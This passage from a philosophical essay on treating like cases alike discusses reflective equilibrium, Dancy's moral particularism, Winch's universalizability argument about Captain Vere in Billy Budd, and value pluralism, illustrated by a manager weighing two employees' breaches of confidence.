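Richard Brandt objected that coherence can't make beliefs credible if there was no reason to believe them initially. Someone seeking reflective equilibrium begins with verdicts she is confident in, but nobody has shown that her confidence makes them likely to be true, so she might end up with beliefs that are coherent but false. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath sharpened the objection with the example of a person who judges that people are morally required to kill at random. If that person held the view calmly and very confidently, with nothing to gain from it, it would count as a considered judgment.

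We can state this difficulty exactly in the formal model. Suppose this person starts out committed to a single principle that requires random killing and to everything that follows from it. Her theory accounts for all her commitments (A = 1), it has only one principle (S = 1), and she has abandoned nothing (F = 1). Her total is therefore 1 whatever the weights, which is higher than the score of the person who had to give up principle Q.

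Defenders answer that the objection works best against narrow equilibrium. In a wide one, the would-be killer has to consider every argument against her principle and every theory of why killing is wrong, and few people would keep the principle after that. But she might, just as Hare's fanatic keeps his ideal after imagining himself as its victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares her to a scientist whose firm belief in creationism spoils his results without discrediting scientific method. The comparison is limited because observations can contradict creationism whatever the scientist believes, and Brandt's complaint was that moral judgments may have no similar check.

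Defenders could instead exclude outrageous judgments at the start, but they would need a standard for what is outrageous, and this would itself be a moral judgment that the method was supposed to examine. Scanlon replies, more convincingly, that we can grant that someone has followed the method conscientiously and still deny that she is justified in accepting the principles she reached. On his view, we should find where her reasoning diverged from ours and ask who judged better there. This seems right, but defenders who accept it concede that reaching equilibrium is not enough for justification. The director has more work to do if her verdicts clash, but she could remove every clash and still have reasoned badly.

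We also cannot count on agreement to expose the mistakes. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modelled a community whose members were each certain to reach an equilibrium, and found it surprisingly difficult to get the community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

### Has consistency reasoning caused moral progress?

Perhaps people with coherent but monstrous moral views are possible but rare, and most people who take consistency seriously become better moral judges. Kumar and Campbell argue that consistency reasoning has helped cause large moral changes, including greater equality between men and women. On their account, people need accurate beliefs about those they have excluded, for example that women can excel in high-status jobs, before treating like cases alike leads them to include more people.

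Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, reply that we have no idea whether this is true. Kumar and Campbell cite three papers on trolley dilemmas, in which the order of the cases affected the verdicts, as evidence that consistency reasoning changes people's minds. None of the studies was designed to test consistency reasoning, and other psychologists have explained such effects differently. Even if Kumar and Campbell are right about the trolleys, generalizing from them to slavery or the treatment of women would be risky. Rehren and Blunden also ask how much of the change moral reasoning is supposed to explain. It may have been an important cause of the decline in homophobic attitudes if it was the main cause of a tenth of that decline, but hardly if it was the main cause of only half a percent.

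There is somewhat better evidence that moral arguments in general can change what people do. Kumar and May report a study in which students read an argument either for vegetarianism or for giving to charity. Those who read about vegetarianism bought slightly more meatless meals in the following weeks, but the argument they read applied a principle about causing pain rather than comparing two cases. Such results make it plausible that reasoning contributes to moral change, but they are far from showing that it changed whole societies. The director still has a good reason to reconsider her verdict on Tomasz, even if very few people have ever changed their minds through such reasoning.

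## Moral particularism: when the same feature counts differently

Suppose the director does clear Tomasz because his case shares the features that decided Ines's. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, would warn her that features which settle one case may not settle another. In *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he argues that a feature can count in favour of one act, count against another, and make no difference to a third.

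Dancy first denied that any substantial moral principle holds without exception. He later claimed that moral thought does not depend on a suitable supply of principles. Chappell (2005), in *Ethics without Principles*, a review of Dancy's later book, objects that nobody could deny this claim taken literally, since people can think morally without principles, just as they can type novels with their elbows. The interesting question is whether they judge *well* without principles.

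In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy distinguishes two meanings of "breaking promises is wrong". It might mean that every act of promise-breaking is wrong overall, or that breaking a promise always counts against an act, although something else may outweigh it. W. D. Ross defended principles of the second, milder kind in 1930, and Dancy rejects even those.

### The stolen book

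Borrowing a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to her. But suppose you find out that she stole it from the library. Dancy thinks you now have no reason at all to return it to her, rather than a reason that the library's claim outweighs. One sign of the difference is what you owe afterwards. Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism*, observes that if you rightly break a promise because of a more pressing duty, you still owe at least an apology. You hardly owe your friend an apology for returning the book to the library.

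Dancy explains such cases by giving different facts different roles, which *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013) defines roughly as follows:

- A *favourer* is a fact that is itself a reason for the act, such as the fact that you borrowed the book from your friend.
- An *enabler* allows another fact to be a reason. On Dancy's view, your friend's owning the book would do this without being a second reason to return it.
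- A *disabler* stops another fact from being a reason, as the theft does.
- An *intensifier* strengthens a reason. If a stranger needs your help, you have a reason to help her, and it may be stronger because nobody else is around.
- An *attenuator* weakens a reason, as the arrival of a second helper might.

Holism about reasons is the claim that a feature which is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or may count the other way. Dancy thinks this is obviously true outside ethics. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and vice versa, the same experience is a reason to believe it is blue. He thinks it would be very strange if moral reasons worked differently.

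### How much belongs in the reason?

Dancy may have described these reasons too briefly. Perhaps your reason to return a book was that you had borrowed it from its rightful owner, which would be a reason in every case. If the friend who lent it turns out to have stolen it, you never had this reason. Hooker says the same about colours. The full reason to believe that a thing is red is that it looks red and you believe conditions are normal. He suggests treating pleasure similarly. Dancy thinks that the pleasure people take in watching a hanging makes the hanging worse. Hooker can agree and still hold that sadistic pleasure always counts against an act, while other pleasure always counts for it.

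Dancy answers that anyone who includes ownership in the reason will have to include everything else that could make a difference. The reason would then contain nearly every fact about the case, and nobody could use it in deliberation. But *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* argues that it is hard to think of more than three or four such additions for any of Dancy's examples. That seems right for the book example. Dancy can still say that nothing guarantees a short list, but this is weaker than the claim that every reason can change its effect.

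Dancy's worry about ever-growing reasons relies on a distinction between two sets of features. He calls the relation between an act's rightness and the features that make it right *resultance*, so the resultance base contains only those features. The supervenience base contains all the act's non-moral features. For Ines, the resultance base might contain little more than the danger on the road. The supervenience base also includes the transport manager's lack of prior knowledge, his power to take away the driver's keys, and thousands of irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the van. On Dancy's view, the danger makes it permissible for Ines to speak but does not guarantee this, because the same danger might not make it permissible in other circumstances. The whole supervenience base does guarantee it, but a list of everything true of the case would be a poor explanation.

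### What no longer follows

If Dancy is right, people who accuse each other of inconsistency often rely on a bad inference:

1. Other people were in danger (F) and the listener had promised nothing (G), and these features made it permissible for Ines to speak.
2. Tomasz's case also has F and G.
3. So it was permissible for Tomasz to speak.

Suppose the shift supervisor had told the machinist to take the guard off. Tomasz would then protect nobody by reporting it to the supervisor, who already knows. F and G are both present, but the danger is no longer a reason to tell the supervisor, while the machinist's trust is still a reason not to.

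Many generalists, as philosophers who think morality depends on principles are called, would also refuse to infer 3 from 1 and 2, because some further consideration might outweigh F and G. The disagreement is about what else could change the verdict. Say that the danger has a weight of 5 in favour of speaking and the broken confidence a weight of 3 against. On the simplest generalist picture, where features keep their weights, the verdict changes only if something with a weight of more than 2 turns up against speaking. On Dancy's view nothing more has to turn up against it, because the supervisor's part in the affair can reduce the 5 to 0. Ross let weights vary with the details, but he would not let a genuine reason vanish or change sides. (The numbers are only an illustration. Dancy denies that any formula turns the reasons in a case into a verdict, and Selim Berker has argued that without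 a formula it is unclear what "counting in favour" even means.)

A generalist can say that the danger was only part of the reason. On this view, Ines was permitted to speak because speaking would remove the danger, which it would not do in Tomasz's case. Both sides then agree that F and G were not enough, but disagree about whether a longer list of features would be.

Holism also weakens tests meant to show that a difference is morally irrelevant. Suppose Singer's reader agrees that distance makes no difference to his duty at the pond. A particularist won't accept that it therefore makes none in famine relief. Dancy does allow the pond to count as evidence, because he thinks a simpler case can show how things might be in a harder one, though not how they must be. A reader who still wants to cite distance should therefore ask what about famine relief could make it matter. If he finds nothing,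 his excuse looks weak, but he has not contradicted himself.

### What still requires one verdict

Particularists generally accept supervenience, so they agree that two cases alike in every non-moral respect need the same verdict. The same goes for one case described in two wordings, such as the two reports about the van. The director can't use holism to justify different verdicts on those reports, because they describe the same facts and so the same enablers and disablers are present.

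The error argument still holds too, provided that "relevantly alike" means alike in *all* the features that determine the verdict. For a particularist, these include enablers, intensifiers and the absence of disablers. If the director believes that Ines and Tomasz don't differ in any of these features but still gives them different verdicts, she is as inconsistent as before, although she has more to check before she can believe this.

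Generalists and particularists usually agree that supervenience does not supply a moral principle. If a complete description of an act fixes whether it is right, then there is a true generalization from complete descriptions to verdicts. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that this generalization would be a huge list of alternatives, full of irrelevant facts, and would not explain why any act was right.

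### Principles with exceptions built in

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept holism for the sake of argument but deny that particularism follows from it. Under the principle "If you borrowed something from a person, that is a reason to return it to her, unless she stole it", the fact that you borrowed something is a reason to return it in one case and no reason in another. The principle is therefore compatible with holism. They suggest that Kant held a view of this kind about happiness, on which the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour if the happiness and the means to it are consistent with the categorical imperative, and otherwise counts for nothing.

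Dancy replies that if holism is true, a set of principles covering all of morality would be a "cosmic accident". McKeever and Ridge answer that this depends on what moral properties are. If being good just *is* being pleasure without malice, it is no accident that pleasure is good except when it is malicious. They also argue that a wise person, who judges reliably in all sorts of new situations, must be responding to a limited number of reasons, enablers and disablers that work in regular ways, even if she can't list them. Mark Schroeder objects that people gain knowledge in other areas without principles. Uri Leibowitz objects that a wise person's skill might fail in a situation unlike any before it.

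Holism alone is therefore not enough to support Dancy's conclusion. He also needs to claim that the exceptions never end. *Particularism Doesn't Flatten* (Hicks 2014) states such a view without arguing for it, holding that no finite, non-moral description of a case is ever enough to fix how a feature counts there. If that is true, the director can never finish checking that two cases are relevantly alike. She could still have good grounds for thinking they are, just as an engineer can have good grounds for thinking a bridge is safe without listing everything that could bring it down.

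### Learning the word "right"

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that there must be moral principles because otherwise nobody could learn moral words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* reconstructs their argument. If N1, N2, N3 and so on are non-moral descriptions of every possible way for an act to be right, then by supervenience every act that fits one of them is right. The list of descriptions may be infinite, so nobody learns "right" by memorizing it. Instead, people learn the word from a limited number of examples and apply it to new acts. The items on the list must therefore share a feature that learners can pick up, and a statement connecting that feature with rightness is a moral principle.

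Dancy answers that people can learn a word from typical examples that have no single feature in common. Birds typically fly and have feathers, but penguins don't fly and some chicks hatch without feathers. A learner picks up the typical properties and calls something a bird if it has enough of them. She may learn "right" in the same way.

This is a good answer to the claim that learners must grasp a feature common to all right acts, but it does not show that no such feature exists. Birds share an ancestry, and people could recognize them long before anyone knew about it. Having *enough* typical properties is also a kind of pattern, though perhaps too vague to be a principle. Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, their argument would not help the director much. She can use the word "permitted" competently without being able to state the pattern, and then she can't use the pattern to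 check her verdict on Tomasz.

### Would you trust a particularist?

Hooker's main objection is practical. In his example, a farmer named Patty asks you to help with her harvest now and promises to help with yours next month. Without help, each of you will go bankrupt. You can't enforce the promise in court, and concern for her reputation won't make her keep it. All you know about her is that she is a particularist who will do whatever she thinks is right. Gerry, a generalist like Ross, makes the same offer, and you can accept only one.

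In Hooker's example, Gerry believes that a promise always counts unless the person who made it was coerced or deceived, or promised to do something immoral. He would break his promise to save the life or limb of a relative or friend, but not to spend the week working for Oxfam. Patty may decide next month that her promise counts for nothing, and any fact could lead her to think so. Hooker concludes that you should deal with Gerry rather than Patty.

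Hooker claims that when two moral views are otherwise equally plausible, we should prefer the one that lets strangers trust each other. He does not assume that Patty would decide badly. He also thinks it is false that breaking a promise is always wrong, although someone who believed this would be even more dependable than Gerry.

Dancy denies that morality is a device people set up for a purpose. He also thinks we can generally rely on people to do what is right, just as we rely on them to act sensibly without first giving them principles of rationality. Chappell replies that it is still easier to predict what people will do from their principles than from their assessment of all the reasons in a case. That is true of simple principles, but generalists usually defend principles with exceptions that take judgment to apply, and people who follow these are less predictable.

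The argument depends heavily on how little you know about Patty. If she told you that promises nearly always bind, and that she would need a good explanation before treating one as void, Gerry would lose most of his advantage. The argument also has no force against someone who thinks a moral view can be true however inconvenient it would be for people to believe it, and Hooker accepts that some particularists will reject his premise about what morality is for. But he is right that people have an interest in being able to predict moral judgments. The workers at the firm, for example, would like to know which confidences the director will expect their colleagues to keep.

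### Tuesdays and shoelaces

Suppose the director resorts to pointing out that Ines heard her confession on a Tuesday and Tomasz heard his on a Thursday. Margaret Little, another particularist, has written that any feature may matter morally given a rich enough story, including the day of the week and the colour of someone's shoelaces.

Everyone can agree that shoelace colour could matter morally in an indirect way. A utilitarian will say that it matters if it affects how much people suffer, and anyone who believes in promises will say that it matters if you promised to wear red shoelaces. McKeever and Ridge think particularists must mean something stronger, that shoelace colour could matter *directly*, as pain does. They object that this "flattens" the moral landscape by treating very different considerations as the same kind of thing.

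Dancy answers that some features are reasons by default. Pain counts against an act unless something prevents it from doing so, whereas shoelace colour counts only if something makes it count. Little and Mark Lance appeal to generalizations that hold in normal conditions. Lying is wrong in those conditions, for example, but bluffing in a game where deception is part of the fun is not. Alan Thomas accepts the charge and says the landscape *is* flat.

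Hicks thinks the charge rests on a mistake about holism. Holism says that a feature which is a reason in one case may count differently in another, but it allows that some features are never reasons. Even if infinitely many features matter, some may not, just as there are infinitely many even numbers but 7 isn't one of them. A particularist can therefore say that the day of the week matters only when it affects something else, such as whether anyone was on duty to receive the report. She then has to accept at least one general truth about morality, that the day of the week never matters directly, and some particularists will find even this too much like a principle.

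Thomas's answer would make accusations of inconsistency very hard to support, because "it was a Thursday" would need no more explanation than "somebody could have lost a hand". On the other views, the director can cite the Thursday only if she can explain why it mattered.

### Does she have to name the difference?

Perhaps the director has looked carefully at both cases and is convinced that Tomasz's report was a betrayal, but she can't say why. Hare would allow this if she admitted that the cases differed in some way. Particularists agree that there must be a difference, because an act can't be wrong for no reason, but many think a good judge may recognize it without being able to state it. John McDowell holds that a virtuous person knows what to do by seeing situations in a distinctive way, not by applying universal principles. According to the Philosophical Quarterly's review of *Ethics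 Without Principles*, Dancy thinks that a competent judge knows what sort of difference a feature can make, and that nobody can fully put this knowledge into words.

Such an ability is not mysterious, since a native speaker can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to give the rule. McKeever and Ridge use this comparison to show that perception is compatible with rules, since grammar has rules. The comparison also shows that someone may notice a difference without being able to name it.

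Prejudice can feel just like perception. The director plays tennis with Ines and may be engaging in what philosophers call special pleading, interpreting the case to suit herself without realizing it. Dancy's remedy is to look again, as hard as one can, at the reasons in the case. Generalists find this unrealistic and recommend adopting principles before one's own interests are involved. Dancy answers that principles distort judgment too, and he describes a person who can't make the obviously right decision because he can't reconcile it with an earlier one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions research in other fields in which rules tend to outperform expert judgment. This gives generalists some support, though the result may not carry over to ethics.

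The director can test her perception without adopting a principle. A colleague could rewrite the two reports without the names, mix them with a dozen others, and give them to her a month later. If she then gives both cases the same verdict, the names were probably affecting her judgment. If she still judges them differently, she is probably responding to something in the cases, though it may be something that shouldn't matter. She would then have a fair reason to keep her opinion for now and go on looking for the difference.

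That would not justify giving Tomasz a written warning. Stephen Darwall argues that people can hold one another accountable only through principles they can state publicly. Particularists reply that people can also do so by citing the reasons, enablers and disablers in the case at hand. On either view, the director has to tell Tomasz something about his case that he could dispute, and she should withdraw the warning until she can.

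## Judgments that may hold only for the person deciding: Winch on Captain Vere

Suppose Tomasz decides he ought to have kept quiet about the machinist. He agrees that Ines was right to speak, and he can't name a difference between the two cases, but he says speaking was wrong *for him*. Unlike the director, whose clashing verdicts were about other people, Tomasz is judging what he himself should have done. Some philosophers think a person can do this without committing himself to any judgment about anyone else.

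Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *What Morality Is Not* (1957) that moral judgments need not be universalizable. One of his examples is a pacifist who thinks he ought to take no part in war but does not criticize responsible people who fight. MacIntyre believed the pacifist had made a moral judgment without prescribing what others should do.

The pacifist's restraint could have other explanations, though. He may think that soldiers act wrongly but are not to blame because they have thought about it honestly, so his verdict on fighting is the same for everybody. Or he may think he ought not to fight because of a religious vow, and then he can say the same of anyone who has taken it. His example supports MacIntyre only if he thinks that a man exactly like him, with the same convictions and the same vow, may fight, and probably few pacifists would say that.

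MacIntyre also had a general argument against making universalizability part of the definition of morality. Frankena replies in *MacIntyre On Defining Morality* that this argument extends G. E. Moore's argument against defining "good", and that if it works, it works against every definition of "moral". It therefore gives no special reason to doubt universalizability. The pacifist example is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a definition, but Peter Winch found a stronger one.

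### Billy Budd

Winch, a British philosopher influenced by Wittgenstein, took his example from Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*, set on a British warship in 1797, soon after mutinies in the fleet. The master-at-arms, Claggart, falsely tells Captain Vere that Billy Budd, a young sailor, is plotting mutiny. Billy has a stammer and, unable to get out a reply, hits Claggart, who dies. The penalty for killing a superior on active service is death. Vere believes that Billy is "innocent before God", but also that an officer must obey the King's law, and he fears that leniency will encourage another mutiny. He persuades a hastily assembled court to convict, and Billy hangs the next morning.

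In *The Universalizability of Moral Judgements* (1965), Winch imagines himself in Vere's place. He thinks he would have found it morally impossible to condemn Billy, yet he also thinks Vere acted rightly. Vaughan (2025) emphasizes in *Moral Particulars in Literature* that Winch does not appeal to any consideration that Vere overlooked. Both men know that Billy is innocent and that a captain has a duty to uphold the law. In *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, Thomas (1997) quotes Winch's general claim that if A says X is the right thing for him to do, and B, in a situation "not relevantly different", says X is the wrong thing for him to do, it can be that "both are correct".

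Winch makes this claim only about judgments in which a person who has to act concludes what he himself ought to do. According to Hertzberg, in *Philosophy as the Art of Disagreement*, Winch had become interested in the significance people attach to their own acts, as distinct from other people's. Winch thought that a person making such a decision finds out something about himself. Vere finds out that he cannot set aside his duty as an officer, and Winch would have found out that he could not send an innocent man to his death. Hertzberg adds that, on this view, what counts as a reason for someone is ultimately an expression of who he is. An argument may get him to see his situation differently, but it won't work as Hare's argument against the creditor was supposed to, by showing that principles he already accepts commit him to a conclusion.

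### Thinking it right does not make it right

Winch denied that an act becomes right for someone merely because he thinks it is. If Vere had wanted to impress the Admiralty, refused to hear the witnesses, or told himself that duty left him no choice when he was really afraid of his officers, then his saying "This is the right thing for me to do" would have been false or insincere.

These conditions rule out many bad decisions, but they do not explain what makes the remaining ones right. Cowley (2006), in *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability*, thinks that nobody has successfully refuted Winch, but that Winch used "moral rightness" ambiguously. The phrase could mean at least two things here. It could mean that Vere decided honestly, took everything seriously and was true to himself, which someone can grant while still saying that hanging Billy was wrong. It could also mean that hanging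 Billy was the correct thing to do, in which case we need to know why it would not have been correct for another captain with the same evidence.

Many readers doubt that Vere's judgment was correct in any sense. In the story, the ship's surgeon thinks Vere should lock Billy up and leave the case to the admiral, and he wonders whether the captain has lost his mind. David Wiggins, though otherwise sympathetic, complained that Winch had overlooked Melville's suggestion that war makes men like Vere dangerously mad. If Vere was simply wrong, the story is a bad example, but Winch needs only one case of this kind to be possible. Thomas, who says Vere condemned Billy unjustly, still thinks such cases are part of moral experience.

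### Is the captain's character part of the case?

Winch's critics can pose a dilemma. Either the difference between his character and Vere's is relevant to what each ought to do, or it is not.

If a captain's character is relevant, the two captains are not in relevantly similar cases, and universalizability still holds. Condemning Billy is right for Vere and for any captain with the same character in the same circumstances. Bessemans (2012) takes this view in *Universalizability in Moral Judgments*, drawing on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai. A bystander can say that Vere did right and admit that he himself would have acted differently, without denying universalizability. Sidgwick's principle already allowed for this, because the differences it accepts include differences in people's natures.

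If character is irrelevant, nothing explains why the verdicts differ, since both captains face the same sailor, the same law and the same danger of mutiny. The error argument then applies, and at least one of them is wrong about what he ought to do.

Winch could say that condemning Billy was optional, which would let Vere condemn him and Winch refuse without inconsistency, but he would then have to give up half of his claim. He said that condemning Billy would have been *wrong* for him, and an optional act isn't wrong.

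The first side of the dilemma looks much better for Winch, but it is hard to say what the relevant trait is. If it is the disposition to conclude, after honest thought, that one must condemn Billy, then condemning him is right for everyone who honestly concludes that it is, which is very close to the view Winch rejected. The principle would also be useless to a captain who is still deciding, because he doesn't know whether he has the trait until he has decided. If the trait is something else, such as a lifelong devotion to the service, other people can look for it in Vere and argue about whether it matters.

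The same questions arise about heroes who say "I had to" but would never say that anyone else had to. Captain Oates might have said this when he walked out into the snow. Maclean (1984), in *What Morality is*, mentions that men apparently had to declare themselves ready to sacrifice their lives in such circumstances before they could join Scott's expedition. If so, Oates may have had a duty, but every other member had made the same declaration.

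Choosing a vocation is perhaps a more natural example than Oates or Vere. Christian Ethics Today's *If It's Right for You Is It Right for Me* discusses people who say that only one way of life would be right for them. A woman who thinks she ought to become a nurse does not usually think that everyone ought to. If her reasons are that she is patient and good with frightened people, they apply to others like her. But she may know a second woman who is just as patient without thinking that this woman ought to be a nurse. She can then say that being good with patients makes nursing a worthwhile choice for both of them, but that only she deeply wants to do it.

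### What would Vere say?

Vere does not talk as if his decision held only for him. Roger Montague and Konstantin Kolenda were among those who replied to Winch in the 1970s. Maclean reports Kolenda's argument that Vere's decision has moral content only if he regards it as correct "for him or for any other captain". Vaughan similarly objects that Vere appeals to what the King's law demands of anyone in his position, and that from his own point of view he has found the answer.

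This is a serious problem for Winch's use of the story. If Vere thinks that any captain ought to condemn Billy, he thinks that Winch ought to condemn Billy too, and Winch denies it. So their judgments contradict each other, and Winch can accept only the part of Vere's judgment that is about Vere. We could invent a more modest captain who says, "I must do this, but I make no claim about what you must do." Kolenda would answer that this captain has not made a moral judgment. But that assumes what MacIntyre and Winch deny, and the captain doesn't sound as if he is expressing a whim.

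Another objection is that the example isn't about two moral judgments. Reid (2019), in *The Ethical and the Political in the Dilemma of Winch's Vere*, responds to Lilian Alweiss, who reads the story as a clash between a moral duty and a political one. On this reading, Vere and Winch might agree that hanging Billy is morally wrong and disagree only about whether a captain's official duty should take priority. But each man still has to decide what he ought to do, all things considered, so we still need to explain how both answers could be correct. Alweiss (2003), in *On Moral Dilemmas*, also argues that people face moral dilemmas only when moral theory fails to provide an answer. If so, Winch's examples give no reason to think that moral problems have force independent of theory.

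### What a person cannot do

Some of Winch's defenders think critics have missed his main point, which is that what is right for a person may depend on what is morally possible for him. When Winch said that he could not have condemned Billy, he meant that Billy's innocence would have stopped him, not that his nerve would have failed. A captain whose hand shook too badly to sign the death warrant might ask his lieutenant to steady it and be grateful for the help, but Winch would not want anyone's help in becoming able to sign.

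A moral impossibility of this kind differs from a belief about what is right. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery. When he gets the chance, he finds that he can't, and he thinks worse of himself for it. So a defender of Winch has a good answer to the charge that, on Winch's view, whatever someone thinks is right is right for him. The defender can say that what is morally possible for someone helps to determine what is right for him, without saying that his opinions do.

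The appeal to moral impossibility does not show that refusing would have been right, however. If Winch cannot condemn Billy, perhaps nobody can demand it of him, but this only excuses him. Some moral impossibilities come from bad values. A captain might find it unthinkable to take a foreign sailor's word against an Englishman's, and that would not make it right for him to ignore the foreigner's testimony. To distinguish this captain from Winch, we have to judge the values that make an act impossible for each. If Winch's horror of killing the innocent makes refusal right for him, it should do the same for any captain who feels it as he does. The appeal therefore explains how character could matter, but does not refute universalizability.

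### Agreeing about everything except what to do

Wiggins called Winch's argument "deeply interesting" and tried to show how two people could agree about all the values in a situation and still reach different decisions. As Thomas explains, Wiggins separated evaluations, such as "Billy is innocent", from practical judgments about what to do. Evaluations are simply true or false. A practical judgment involves being disposed to act, and Wiggins compared practical reasoning to a kind of mathematics in which people partly discover and partly construct the answer. Because there are many values, some incommensurable, the evaluations do not always settle what to do.

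Samuel Guttenplan objected that this division is unstable. If it is a fact that Billy is innocent and a fact that a mutiny would be terrible, it is hard to see why there should be no fact about which matters more in this case. The variety of values doesn't explain why there should be no such fact just when someone has to choose. Wiggins soon gave up the sharp contrast and claimed that judgments about practical reasons have all the marks of plain truth.

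Thomas wanted a solution that would work even if Guttenplan was right. He argues that a moral judgment has two aspects. As a claim about the values in a situation, it is judged by whether it is true, and people with different points of view can translate their claims into one another's terms. As the maxim of someone about to act, it is tied more closely to the agent's own point of view. This helps to explain why the person who must do the killing may judge differently from someone watching. But it is not enough by itself to distinguish Vere from Winch, because Winch imagines himself as the captain, so both men have the participant's point of view.

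### Reasons and explanations

Joseph Raz divides the question better in *The Truth in Particularism* (2000). He distinguishes the reasons that guide an agent from whatever explains why the act was good or bad, and argues that this explanation has to extend beyond the agent's own reason for acting. Vere thinks about the King's law and the danger of mutiny. He does not think about being the kind of man who puts duty first, and he would seem rather self-absorbed if he did. But the kind of man he is may still be part of why he acted rightly.

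On Raz's view, the reasons for condemning Billy and the reasons for sparing him are incommensurable, so neither defeats the other. A captain can recognize every reason that moved Vere and still rightly refuse, so Vere's reasons do not universalize, but the explanation of why he acted rightly does, because any other captain of whom it is true also acts rightly. Raz thinks there must always be such an explanation. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Value, Respect, and Attachment* describes his account of value, in which the universality of values follows from their intelligibility, since anything good or bad must have an explanation of why it is so. He does not rely on supervenience here because he sees no reason to believe in it, as Roberts notes in *The Truth in The Truth in Particularism*.

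This answers the dilemma by putting character on the first side without making it one of the agent's reasons. Character would then work much like an enabler in Dancy's sense. The answer also shows a limit of the argument that a judge's reasons commit her to the same verdict wherever they recur, because Vere can state all his reasons sincerely and completely, and they may still be only part of what makes his act right.

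Raz's account has more trouble with Winch's word "wrong". If neither set of reasons defeats the other, each captain seems to be permitted either to condemn Billy or not to, and his character explains only which he chose. For condemning Billy to be wrong for Winch, something must forbid him to do what those reasons permit. Perhaps a person ought not to betray the values he has built his life on, even for other values that are no worse. That is plausible, but it is a general claim about people, so it applies to Vere as much as to Winch.

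In *Figuring Things Out, Morally Speaking*, Zaibert concludes that the principle of treating like cases alike survives only in a very narrow form. If any part of a person's character may affect what he ought to do, two agents will hardly ever be relevantly alike, and the principle will seldom require them to act in the same way. It is less clear that the principle is also narrow for people judging others.

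### How far the example reaches

Winch changes only the person who has to decide. If another sailor, just as innocent, had killed Claggart in the same way, Vere would have had to condemn him too. And if one reader says that Vere acted rightly and another says that he acted wrongly, in the same sense of "rightly", they can't both be correct. Winch himself makes such a judgment when he says that Vere was right.

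We can test whether someone really accepts such a verdict by asking what he would do about it. Suppose Winch is aboard the ship Vere commands. Winch could believe that hanging Billy is right for Vere and still refuse to take part. But if he tried to free Billy in the night because he thought the hanging unjust, it would be hard to believe that he thought Vere was right.

The director can't use Winch to defend her verdicts on Ines and Tomasz, because she was not the one deciding whether to break a confidence. She could say that Tomasz's character made it wrong for him to speak, but then she would have to say what about his character made it wrong, and he could dispute it. Tomasz's regret doesn't help her either. He may decide that he is not the sort of person who should report a colleague, and resolve to live differently. But his regret is not evidence that he broke a standard that applies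 to the staff, which is what the director claimed when she gave him a written warning.

Vere is also acting as a judge, so the example is a poor guide to decisions people make on behalf of an institution. Suppose two equally innocent sailors kill two equally malicious officers on different ships, and Vere, the captain of one ship, hangs his sailor while Winch, the captain of the other, spares his. Even if each captain was true to himself, the first sailor can ask why he must die when the second will live. "Because your captain is Vere" is a terrible answer for a court to give. The New York immigration judges who disagreed so widely about asylum could hardly defend their rulings by citing their own characters. A judge who finds it morally impossible to pass a sentence may have good reason to step down, but that doesn't mean the correct sentence depends on who passes it.

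If Vere condemns Billy and a month later spares a sailor in an identical case, he is again deciding for himself, but he can't explain the different verdicts by a difference between two people making the decision. He might say that he found out something about himself each time. Both discoveries can be genuine only if he changed in between, and by more than a change of mood. Hanging Billy might have changed him that much. If he didn't change, he was wrong about himself at least once.

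Somebody who gives advice has even less room to vary his judgments. Suppose Vere writes to a chaplain on the night before the trial, fears the letter is lost, and writes again in different words. The chaplain replies to the first letter that Vere must condemn Billy and to the second that he must not. The same man has asked about the same act, so nothing in Winch's argument allows both answers to be correct. If the chaplain can't tell what is morally possible for Vere, he can say so in both replies. He may also advise another captain differently if he knows something about the two men that explains the difference. But if the chaplain could never hang an innocent man himself, that is a fact about him and doesn't answer either captain's question.

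## Value pluralism: when reasons leave more than one answer open

Ines's report leaves the director with a driver who should not be on the road. The director can send him to a clinic on 26 weeks' paid leave, or move him to a desk job and spend the money this saves on shorter shifts for the other drivers. The leave would help him more, but the shorter shifts would do more for his colleagues. She chooses the leave. Six months later another driver confesses to the same thing, in circumstances that match in every way that matters, and she chooses the desk job. If one plan was better, she chose wrongly in one of the two cases, but perhaps neither plan was better than the other.

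Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values. It doesn't imply that the director was free to choose. Boot's *Problems of Incommensurability* compares a society whose citizens have basic liberties and enough to live on with a richer society that lacks those liberties. Liberty and wealth have no common unit, but we can still rank the first society higher if basic liberties matter more than extra wealth for people who already have enough. And monism, the view that there is only one basic value, doesn't guarantee a ranking. Ruth Chang's *Introduction* to a collection she edited cites Mill's view that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. If Mill was right, it might be impossible to rank two pleasures even if only pleasure mattered.

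Some writers call two *values* incommensurable when they have no common unit. Others call two *options* incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Only the second kind of incommensurability would leave the director without a best plan. Boot thinks it occurs when neither of the competing values is clearly more important and the options differ significantly in both. If the desk job saved only enough to shorten each shift by a minute, that difference would be too small, and the leave would plainly be better.

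### A small improvement

Why not say that the two plans are equally good? The usual answer is what Chang calls the Small Improvement Argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. The director's choice has the same structure:

1. 26 weeks' leave is neither better nor worse than the desk plan.
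2. 27 weeks' leave is better than 26 weeks' leave.
3. 27 weeks' leave is not better than the desk plan.
4. So 26 weeks' leave and the desk plan are not equally good either.

Line 4 follows because anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. So if an extra week doesn't settle the director's choice, the original plans were not equally good.

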